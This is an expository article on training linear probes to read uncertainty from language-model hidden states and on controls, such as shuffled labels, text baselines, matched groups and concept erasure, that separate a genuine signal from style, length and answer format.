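# Linear probes for model uncertainty: telling an internal signal from style, length and answer format

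## How a linear probe is trained to read uncertainty

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out whether those activations carry information about some property of the text. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. Probes are common in research on large language models because these models give false answers in the same fluent prose as true ones, so a reader often cannot tell them apart from the text alone. If the activations differ between true and false answers, a probe can flag answers that are likely to be false. It also takes less compute than rival methods that ask the model the same question many times, because it needs only one pass through the model.

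Many linear probes for uncertainty score well, but it is harder to say what they detect. An answer the model is unsure of may also be longer, vaguer or a reply to an oddly worded question, and because of how researchers build probes, a probe can score well by detecting any of these features instead.

### Hidden states, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list on its own. Neither block overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it, and the running total is the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the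 Same Directions*, define the hidden state of a token after layer ℓ as exactly this total:

h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ)

Here e is the embedding, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, so each token yields 29 hidden-state vectors, one for the embedding and one for each layer.

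In models that write from left to right, attention runs only backwards, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The token at which a researcher reads the hidden state therefore determines which part of the text could have influenced it.

### The first "do I know this" predictor

Training a predictor of a model's own knowledge goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in the Anthropic paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They wanted to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before the model proposed one. For each question in TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". An extra output unit on top of the model produced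 P(IK) at the last token of the question.

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the new unit, so theirs was not yet a linear probe in the sense used here, and the training could have created part of the signal that the unit then measured. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the model frozen in *SCIURus*. They drew 32 answers per question, counted those that contained an accepted answer, and saved the last layer's output at the last token of the question. They then trained a logistic classifier on these vectors to predict the share of correct answers, so if the model gets a question right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47. They held out 20% of the questions for testing.

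### Choosing the label

A linear probe learns to predict whatever its training labels measure, and four different kinds of label are called uncertainty. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia sixteen times, and it answers "Sydney" every time, without hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think".

| Label | What it marks | Verdict on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Whether the question has an answer in the information given, or at all | Certain: the question has an answer |
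| Correctness | Whether the model's answer matches a reference answer | Uncertain: the capital is Canberra |
| Semantic uncertainty | How far repeated answers differ in meaning | Certain: all sixteen agree |
| Hedging (verbal uncertainty) | How much doubt the wording expresses | Certain: a flat statement |

The usual measure of semantic uncertainty is semantic entropy, described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The simplest way to compute it is to sample several answers to the same question and group those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer. The semantic entropy is −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is a group's share of the samples. It is zero when all the answers agree and increases as they spread more evenly over different meanings.

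Farquhar and colleagues propose semantic entropy only as a detector of arbitrary errors, and the Sydney case shows why that restriction matters. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error like this self-consistent, meaning that the model's default answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They scored detectors by AUROC, explained below, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On science questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 when the errors varied from sample to sample and 0.46 when they did not. A small neural network trained on the hidden states with correctness labels dropped less, from 0.92 to 0.79. In larger models, the varying errors became rarer, while the self-consistent ones stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

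These cases are not rare. Sadeghi and Becker sorted wrong answers to PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities, by how often the same wrong answer appeared in five samples. In two of their three models, errors that appeared at least four times outnumbered those that appeared at most twice (259 to 180 in Llama, 576 to 328 in Gemma). Longer reasoning does not remove the problem in newer models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that reasoning makes errors more consistent. A probe for one of the four labels may therefore be a poor probe for another, so readers need to know which label a paper used to interpret its "uncertainty direction".

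A label can measure something other than what its name suggests. In the PopQA experiment, Sadeghi and Becker labeled a question "unknown" if none of six answers was correct. But the models were allowed to reply "I don't know", and these replies made up 68% to 92% of the "unknown" class. They point out that the resulting direction mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will answer correctly.

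The method used to grade answers also affects the probe. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three sets of automatic correctness labels, including one based on word overlap with the reference answer and another based on a second language model's verdict. Probes trained on the second model's verdicts performed best. Word overlap can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong, so a probe trained on those labels may learn to detect phrasing.

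### Choosing the layer and the read-out position

The layer is easier to choose. Sadeghi and Becker picked one in advance, a little under halfway through the model's layers, and then tested ten depths. In every model, the chosen layer's AUROC, averaged over their concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. Tan and colleagues instead used the layer that did best on a separate validation set. Both methods are sound, but it is a mistake to try every layer on the test questions and report the best one, because some layer will score well by luck.

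The read-out position matters more here, since it decides which surface features lie within the probe's reach.

A probe that reads the last token of the prompt can't pick up hedged wording or the length or layout of an answer, because the model hasn't generated anything yet. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reads there for that reason. The probe can still pick up the prompt's own length, topic and vocabulary. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last prompt token of 444 programming tasks predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, while the number of tokens in the prompt alone reached 0.657.

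The hidden state at the last token of a response depends on everything before it, but also heavily on the token itself. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the hidden state at the full stop that ended each true or false statement. When they read it at the last word instead, the statements sometimes clustered by that word, so those ending in "China" were grouped together whether true or false. Multiple-choice questions raise a similar difficulty. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reads the hidden state at tokens that belong to each option, either its letter or part of its text, and that state will reflect the particular letter or words.

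Averaging over the whole response is the most exposed position:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

where T is the number of response tokens. Every "possibly", every bullet point and every stock phrase of refusal goes into this average. Dividing by T does not remove length, either, because a long answer contributes hidden states from late positions that a short answer never reaches. An average can also dilute the signal. When Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, averaged the question tokens in with the answer token on a multiple-choice test, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.83 to 0.76, though three other models lost less than 0.01.

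One compromise is to stop reading after a fixed number of tokens, which makes every response the same length but does not remove differences in vocabulary. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with logic puzzles. Among answers that had not yet stated a solution after 48 tokens, hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier given only the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens.

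### Fitting the probe

With labels y (1 for uncertain, 0 for certain) and one hidden state h per example, the most common method is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state h by a weight and adds the results. The function σ maps this sum, plus an offset b, to a number p between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that y is 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], a loss that is largest when the probe is confident and wrong.

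The difference of means needs no such search. One averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The score of a new example is again w·h. The two methods generally give different directions because logistic regression, unlike the difference of means, accounts for how the examples within a class spread out.

Suppose an activation vector h has two entries. Doubt d adds only to the first, and length l adds equally to both, so h = (d + l, l). If long and short answers are equally common in both classes, the difference of means points along (1, 0), and the score is d + l, which varies with length as well as doubt. Logistic regression can do better because it finds roughly (1, −1), where the score is (d + l) − l = d and length cancels.

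If the uncertain answers are also longer, by one unit of length for each unit of doubt, the difference of means becomes (2, 1) and the score becomes 2(d + l) + l = 2d + 3l. The score now gives length more weight than doubt, though a researcher who found this direction would in good faith call it "uncertainty". Logistic regression avoids this problem only if the entries are free of noise. When they are noisy, length helps predict the label, so the fitted probe gives it weight.

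In real models the gap between the two methods can be wide. The Fisher discriminant, a close relative of logistic regression, corrects the difference of means for the spread within classes: w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker tested a regularised form of it on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. It reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. Marks and Tegmark nevertheless defend the difference of means. They argue that logistic regression, even when it classifies better, can tilt away from interfering features and so miss the direction along which the model represents the property.

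The hidden state has thousands of entries, and the training set often has only about a thousand examples. With more weights than examples, logistic regression can usually separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training questions is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned to read uncertainty. Researchers limit overfitting by penalising large weights, by stopping training early or, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, by first compressing each hidden state to 16 numbers. With these limits, probes need little data. Srey and colleagues found that hidden-state probes improved only modestly beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples.

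### Testing on held-out questions

The probe is tested on questions that were not used to fit it. Srey and colleagues split their questions 80 to 20 into training and test sets. They also computed the scaling of the hidden states from the training set alone, since any statistic computed over all the questions lets the test questions influence the probe.

The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and for a small set one can count it by hand. Say a probe for wrong answers gives these six scores:

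- wrong answers: 0.9, 0.7, 0.4
- right answers: 0.6, 0.3, 0.2

There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 0.9 beats all three right ones, and so does the one at 0.7. The one at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.2 but loses to 0.6. That makes 8 wins out of 9, an AUROC of 0.89. (A tie would count as half a win.)

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves it at 0.89, but the probe's average predicted chance of error falls to about 5% when half the answers are wrong, so the probe is very poorly calibrated. A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers it scores near 0.7 are wrong. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between predicted and actual error rates.

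A predictor can rank questions well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, its AUROC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864), but its Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.151). The Brier score is the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Calibration can often be fixed after training by fitting a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies on labelled data, but this can't fix a poor ranking because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

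### What a high score leaves open

AUROC measures the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that a probe ranks in the correct order, regardless of which feature it uses to rank them. If every wrong answer in a data set were longer than every right one, a probe that tracked only length would score a perfect 1. Testing on held-out questions from the same data set would not reveal the problem, because the wrong answers there would also be longer.

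Kadavath and colleagues noted early on that their predictor might be learning "how hard is this question in general?" instead of whether this particular model knows the answer. When they moved the trivia-trained predictor to other tasks, its AUROC fell to 0.606 on a word-completion test and 0.624 on school mathematics. Four years later, Srey and colleagues found the same pattern: probes on raw hidden states did very well on the datasets they were trained on but lost much of their advantage elsewhere, perhaps because they had learned patterns specific to one task. Such a drop is a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't show what the probe learned. A probe that relied on length, wording, difficulty or answer format would show the drop, and so would one that read a genuine uncertainty signal that the model encodes differently from task to task. Telling these explanations apart requires controls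 that each test a specific alternative.

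## How to test whether a probe reads only surface features

A probe that separates true statements from false ones on a new subject can still fail when those statements are negated, so negation is a useful test. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30B to tell true statements from false ones, using small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. After training on statements about cities, animals and similar subjects, the probes judged 81% to 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions of some of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

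The probes scored below chance, but above the roughly 18% expected of a probe that ignored the "not" and judged each negated statement as if it were the original. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not elsewhere, such as "true and contains no negation".

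*Truth is Universal* (2024) addressed this failure with a classifier that reached 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements. But negation was only one of the rival explanations Levinstein and Herrmann listed. A probe could also have been tracking "true and commonly believed" or "true and in the style of Wikipedia" and done just as well on the original statements, so each rival explanation needs its own test.

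### A toy example with hedged answers

Suppose a model's hidden states have only two entries. The first, the uncertainty axis, is 1 if the model is uncertain and 0 if it is not. The second, the style axis, is 3 if the answer hedges and 0 if it is flat. Uncertain answers hedge 80% of the time and certain answers 20% of the time. A data set with 100 of each looks like this:

| Answers | Hidden state | Number |
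|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, hedged | (1, 3) | 80 |
| Uncertain, flat | (1, 0) | 20 |
| Certain, hedged | (0, 3) | 20 |
| Certain, flat | (0, 0) | 80 |

A probe that reads only the style axis correctly ranks 6,400 of the 10,000 possible pairs of one uncertain and one certain answer, ties on 3,200 and gets 400 wrong, for an AUROC of 0.80 with ties counted as half. Among hedged answers alone, or flat answers alone, it gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50.

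The difference of means is (1, 2.4) − (0, 0.6) = (1, 1.8). This direction is about 61 degrees from the uncertainty axis, so it is closer to the style axis. Its AUROC is still 0.96, because it misranks only the 400 pairs that pair a flat uncertain answer (score 1) with a hedged certain one (score 5.4).

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The easiest control is to shuffle the labels among the examples and train the probe again. Since the new labels are unrelated to the hidden states, the AUROC on held-out examples should be close to 0.5. If it is well above that, the result is probably due to chance, for instance because the researcher tried many layers and kept the best. A single shuffle can also give a high or low score by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeated the procedure ten times and took the mean.

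Shuffling the labels doesn't show whether a probe reads a surface feature. In the toy example, it breaks the labels' link to style as well as their link to uncertainty, so the probe that reads style drops from 0.80 to 0.50 and passes the test. Shuffling can also miss leaks. If a question appears in both the training and test sets, the two copies get unrelated random labels, so memorizing the first doesn't help with the second.

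Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed random labels with some structure left in. They were studying probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising the word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

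selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity, the gap between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real task but also learned 92.8% of the random tags. Its selectivity was therefore only 4.5 points, and much of its success on the real task might come from memorization. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such networks, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. These results are a good argument for linear probes, though the linear probe's accuracy on the random tags shows that it can memorize too.

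Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also changed which one looked better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. The random tags depend on the word, and the hidden state encodes the word, so a representation that makes words easy to recognise will raise control accuracy with any probe. Selectivity therefore measures the probe and the representation together.

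A more serious problem for uncertainty probes is that a probe can have high selectivity while reading only style. The toy style reader scores 0.80 on the real labels and 0.50 on labels drawn at random for each answer, so its selectivity is high, at 0.30, even though it reads no uncertainty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is therefore too generous in describing high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

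The control's labels should depend on the suspected surface feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will let that run succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so position predicts the labels as well as before. Across 50 probes, AUROC was always higher on the real labels than on the labels shuffled within positions, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position cannot explain the whole score.

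The same shuffle detects the toy style reader. Shuffling labels among the hedged answers, and separately among the flat ones, still leaves 80% of the hedged answers labeled "uncertain". The style reader scores 0.80 before and after the shuffle, so its selectivity is zero.

### What the text alone can predict

A text-only baseline measures how well a classifier can do without hidden states. The classifier trains on the same labels as the probe, but its only input is the text, usually as weighted word counts. In the toy example, a program that searches for "perhaps" and "I think" would score 0.80, so we would learn nothing new about the model from a probe with the same score.

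A classifier with a single rule can sometimes score about as well as a trained detector. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked claims that the source material did not support. The model had to answer questions, summarize, or turn structured data into prose. For LLaMA-2 7B, 86% of the data-to-prose responses contained an unsupported claim, compared with 52% and 46% for the other two tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore wrote a classifier that flags every data-to-prose response and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71. SAPLMA, a neural network trained on hidden states, had 0.70, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that uses the model's attention and internal updates, had 0.73 to 0.75. A linear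 probe could identify the data-to-prose task perfectly from the hidden states, so a detector could easily use the same shortcut.

Beating the baseline rules out only the surface features that the baseline captures. Word counts ignore word order, for example, so a probe can beat them by reading word order. But a baseline can also be too strong. The hidden states are computed from the text, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle work out from the text anything that a probe finds in them. If a second large language model matches the probe, it may be using the meaning of the question, so the match doesn't show that the probe's signal is superficial.

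Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also mislead, as Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out. A hidden state might hold exactly what the words leave out and still predict the label less well than the words do. Their solution is to give the baseline features to both probes and add the hidden state to only one. With B for the baseline features and h for the hidden state, the two comparisons are:

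plain subtraction: Perf(h) − Perf(B)

conditional probing: Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is any performance measure, [B; h] is the vectors B and h joined end to end, and the zeros replace the hidden state.

If the uncertainty axis in the toy example carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the hidden state has no style axis, the hidden state alone has an AUROC of 0.76 and the wording alone still has 0.80. The best combination of the two reaches about 0.885, so the hidden states add 0.085 to what the wording can predict. Subtracting the wording's AUROC from the hidden state's gives −0.04, which misses this contribution.

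Hewitt and colleagues compared plain subtraction with conditional probing on the language model RoBERTa. Plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself faded, while information derived from context remained. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends across layers.

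A gain over B means only that the hidden states add something to B. If B counts hedges but not length, and the hidden states also encode length, the gain may come from length. The joined vector is also far longer than B, so a probe trained on it overfits more easily and may understate what the hidden states contribute.

### Matched groups and minimal pairs

Another approach is to compare only examples that share the surface feature, which can lower or raise a score. The style reader falls from 0.80 overall to 0.50 within each style group. The difference-of-means probe rises from 0.96 to 1.00, because all its errors came from comparing hedged answers with flat ones.

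In the RAGTruth data, both methods scored lower when responses were compared only within the same task. ReDeEP's AUROC for LLaMA-2 7B was 0.73 over all responses, but 0.64 within question answering, 0.58 within summarization and 0.40 within data-to-prose. A logistic regression probe on hidden states fell from 0.80 to between 0.64 and 0.69. Much of the probe's overall score therefore came from telling tasks apart, but it could still distinguish good responses from bad ones somewhat within each task.

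Another test is to hold the context fixed, for example by comparing correct and incorrect answers from the same persona prompt, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising which character is speaking. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt.

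Matching controls only for features that someone has thought of and measured. Matching on hedging, topic and length together may also leave only a handful of answers in each group. A feature such as length has to be grouped into bins, and answers in the same bin will still vary somewhat in length.

A researcher can match the classes in advance by writing minimal pairs, each made of two inputs that share almost every word but have opposite labels. A probe then cannot use topic, length or most of the vocabulary to separate the classes. But if the researcher makes the same edit in every pair, the probe can use that edit, which is also a surface feature.

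Levinstein and Herrmann found this problem with contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe on statements and their negations without truth labels. It requires only that the two probabilities in a pair add up to about 1 and that neither is near 0.5. A probe can meet both conditions by tracking whether the statements are true or by detecting the word "not". On LLaMA 30B's last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true, and its accuracy was 55%. Good pairs need edits in both directions, so that "not" appears in as many true statements as false ones.

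### Test sets without the cue, or with a misleading one

A probe trained on flawed data can still be tested on data that does not share those flaws. In the toy example, if hedging is equally common among certain and uncertain answers in a new test set, the style reader drops to 0.50 and the difference-of-means probe drops from 0.96 to 0.75. If the new set reverses the cue, with hedging in 20% of uncertain answers and 80% of certain ones, the style reader scores 0.20 and the difference-of-means probe scores 0.36.

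The probe scores far below chance on the reversed set, yet it still ranks every pair correctly within each style group, so its direction contains a real uncertainty signal but gives style too much weight. The below-chance results on negated sentences may have a similar explanation, and they don't establish that LLaMA 30B lacked any representation of truth.

A good score on misleading examples is stronger evidence, because relying on the surface cue would lower the score. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes from four models on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three labels of a query right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for text-only classifiers. The labels describe the capabilities a query calls for, such as looking something up or changing a record, so the result supports the method but doesn't test uncertainty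 probes.

Designers of such tests still have to guess which cues a probe might use. Testing the probe on a wholly different data set avoids that guesswork but changes many things at once. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.51. The new data differed in task, topic, prompt format and type of error, so the cause of the fall is unclear. A test set that changes only the hedging checks for just one cue, but its results are much easier to interpret.

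### Subtracting what the surface feature predicts

Residualization tries to remove a surface feature by arithmetic. Let c be the feature, say 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a flat one. A least-squares regression predicts each entry of the hidden state from c, and the researcher keeps what the prediction misses:

h̃ = h − (a + b·c)

Here a and b are vectors of fitted coefficients. The researcher then trains the uncertainty probe on h̃. The researcher can apply the same method to a probe's score instead of the hidden state.

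In the toy example, this removes the style axis entirely, as intended, but it also changes the uncertainty axis. Hedged answers have an average uncertainty of 0.8 and flat ones 0.2, and the regression subtracts those averages. An uncertain answer is left with 0.2 if it hedged and 0.8 if it did not. A certain answer is left with −0.8 if it hedged and −0.2 if it did not. The gap between the averages for uncertain and certain answers shrinks from 1 to 0.64.

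With the same noise as before, residualization lowers the uncertainty axis's AUROC over all the answers from 0.76 to 0.67. Within each style group, the AUROC stays at 0.76 because the regression subtracts the same number from every answer in the group. After residualization, the AUROC over all the answers therefore understates how well the axis works among answers of the same style.

Partial correlation is a related measure that adjusts both the score s and the label y. It is the correlation between what remains of each after regression on c:

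ρ(s, y | c) = (r_sy − r_sc · r_yc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Each r is an ordinary correlation between two of the variables. In the toy data, style correlates with the label at 0.60. A probe that reads style plus a little random noise has a partial correlation of zero, because only the noise remains after controlling for c. The noisy uncertainty axis has an ordinary correlation of 0.45 and a partial correlation of 0.37.

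Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, uses regression and partial correlation to separate a probe's signal from the confidence visible in the model's output. He fits the regression on training tokens only and applies the same coefficients to the test tokens, so the test data cannot influence the adjustment. He computes the partial correlation on ranks rather than raw values, which makes it less sensitive to extreme values and to curved relationships that always rise or always fall. Because a linear adjustment can miss nonlinear relationships, he also repeats the control with a small neural network in place of the regression.

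An adjustment is also limited by how well c measures the feature. If a program counts "perhaps" and "possibly" but misses "if I remember correctly", some hedging will remain in the residuals, and the probe can still use it. The same applies to residualizing on a question's vocabulary or a response's length.

### Erasing a direction, and what LEACE guarantees

Projection removes a direction from the hidden states instead of subtracting a prediction. For a direction v of length 1, the result is:

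h′ = h − (h·v)v

If v is the toy example's style axis, this sets the second entry to zero and leaves the first unchanged. The gap between uncertain and certain answers stays at 1, whereas regression reduces it to 0.64.

In a real model, the style axis has to be estimated. Subtracting the average flat state from the average hedged state is more accurate when done within one class, using only the uncertain answers or only the certain ones. In the toy data this gives (0, 3), the true style axis. Using all the answers together gives (0.6, 3), which tilts about 11 degrees towards uncertainty because hedged answers are more often uncertain, and projecting it out leaves a gap of only 0.63. The within-class estimate needs enough flat uncertain answers and hedged certain ones, which are the rarest kinds when the confound is strong.

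Removing one direction does not always remove a feature, because the rest of the hidden state may still predict it. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor of a categorical feature can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class of that feature has the same average hidden state. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, including the one used to fit logistic regression.

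LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, is the transformation that makes those averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean μ. W then rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is subtracted from h. For a feature with two values, such as hedged or flat, the subtracted part lies along one direction. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies whose BERT hidden states encoded the subject's gender. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

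A researcher can test an uncertainty probe by erasing hedging from the hidden states, retraining the probe and measuring how much of its AUROC remains. In the toy example, LEACE gives the same result as regression, a gap of 0.64, because the style axis encodes hedging without error. LEACE minimizes the total change to the hidden states, so it does not specifically protect the uncertainty axis.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a neural network may still recover the feature. This may partly explain what happened with contrast-consistent search. Before training, Levinstein and Herrmann subtracted the plain statements' average from the plain statements and the negated statements' average from the negated ones. This made the two averages equal, but their small neural networks could still tell the groups apart.

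*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the guarantee doesn't cover AUROC either. Suppose three hedged answers score 0, 0 and 3, and three unhedged answers score 1 each. Both groups average 1, but the unhedged answer scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also distinguishes erasure over a whole data set from erasure within each class of the task. In the toy example, erasure over the whole data set gives hedged and flat answers the same average residual, but among uncertain answers the hedged ones have residuals of 0.2 and the flat ones 0.8. Anyone who knows that an answer is uncertain can therefore tell its style from the "erased" hidden state.

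### When hedging is a consequence of uncertainty

The toy data could have come about in two ways. The data set may mix medical questions with trivia, and the model may have learned to hedge on medical questions whether or not it can answer them correctly. If the medical questions also happen to be harder, hedging correlates with uncertainty without being caused by it. Hedging is then a confound, and a probe that relies on it will fail on easy medical questions. Alternatively, uncertainty may cause the model to hedge, in which case the regression removed part of the signal the researcher was looking for.

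Both explanations can produce the same four rows of numbers, including the drop from 1 to 0.64, so we can't tell them apart by any calculation on those rows. It is fair to attribute to the wording everything it predicts if the claim is that a probe would add something for a user who can already see the wording. But if the claim is that the model encodes uncertainty, the adjusted figure is too low whenever doubt causes hedging.

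Regression removes more of the gap when the model's hedging tracks its uncertainty more closely. If 90% of uncertain answers and 10% of certain ones hedged, regression would shrink the gap to 0.36. If the model hedged exactly when it was uncertain, the gap would be zero, and a probe that read an internal uncertainty signal perfectly would appear to detect only style. Matching would not help either, because there would be no unhedged uncertain answers to compare with unhedged certain ones.

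A probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt cannot be detecting hedges in the answer, because the model has not written any yet. However, that state may still encode a plan to hedge, or a feature of the question that leads to hedging.

A more direct test is to change the style of the model's answers while keeping its knowledge the same. A researcher can instruct the model to hedge on questions it reliably answers correctly, and to answer without hedging on questions where its answers vary. In the toy example, an easy question with a forced hedge moves from (0, 0) to (0, 3). The difference-of-means score rises from 0 to 5.4, while a probe along the uncertainty axis stays at 0. In a real model, the instruction might affect more than style, so the researcher should check that the answers have not changed. Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states during a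 run, tests a separate question, whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

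## Whether a passage contains the answer

In a reading-comprehension test, a model receives a passage and a question about it, and sometimes the passage lacks the answer. Answerability is easier to label here than elsewhere because the label depends only on the text, not on what the model knows. Models often answer unanswerable questions anyway. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether a model's hidden states still show that the answer is missing when the model makes one up.

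### Probes at the first generated token

They tested three instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, with 11, 20 and 30 billion parameters. The questions came from three collections, whose unanswerable questions have different origins:

- **SQuAD 2.0.** People wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph that look answerable but are not.
- **Natural Questions (NQ).** These are real Google queries. To make one unanswerable, Slobodkin and colleagues swapped the paragraph containing the answer for the most similar other paragraph in the same article.
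- **MuSiQue.** Each question needs facts from several paragraphs. In the unanswerable version, a similar but unhelpful paragraph stands in for at least one of them.

For each model and collection, they ran 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable training questions, saved the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, and fitted a logistic regression on these states. They did this with two prompts. The regular prompt only asked for an answer, and the other added a hint, such as an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

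They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that get flagged):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

They scored the models' own replies in the same way, counting "unanswerable", "N/A", "I don't know" and the like as flags. The table gives the results for Flan-T5-xxl in percent. The last column shows the score for flagging every question, which depends on the mix of questions in each test set.

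| Collection | Replies, no hint | Replies, hint | Probe, no hint | Probe, hint | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 66.7 |
| NQ | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 57.4 |

Without the hint, Flan-T5 had an F1 of 5.7 on NQ, which means it declined to answer only about 3% of the unanswerable questions, yet the probe reached 86.1. Across all three models and collections, the probes scored between 75.5 and 90.4 without the hint.

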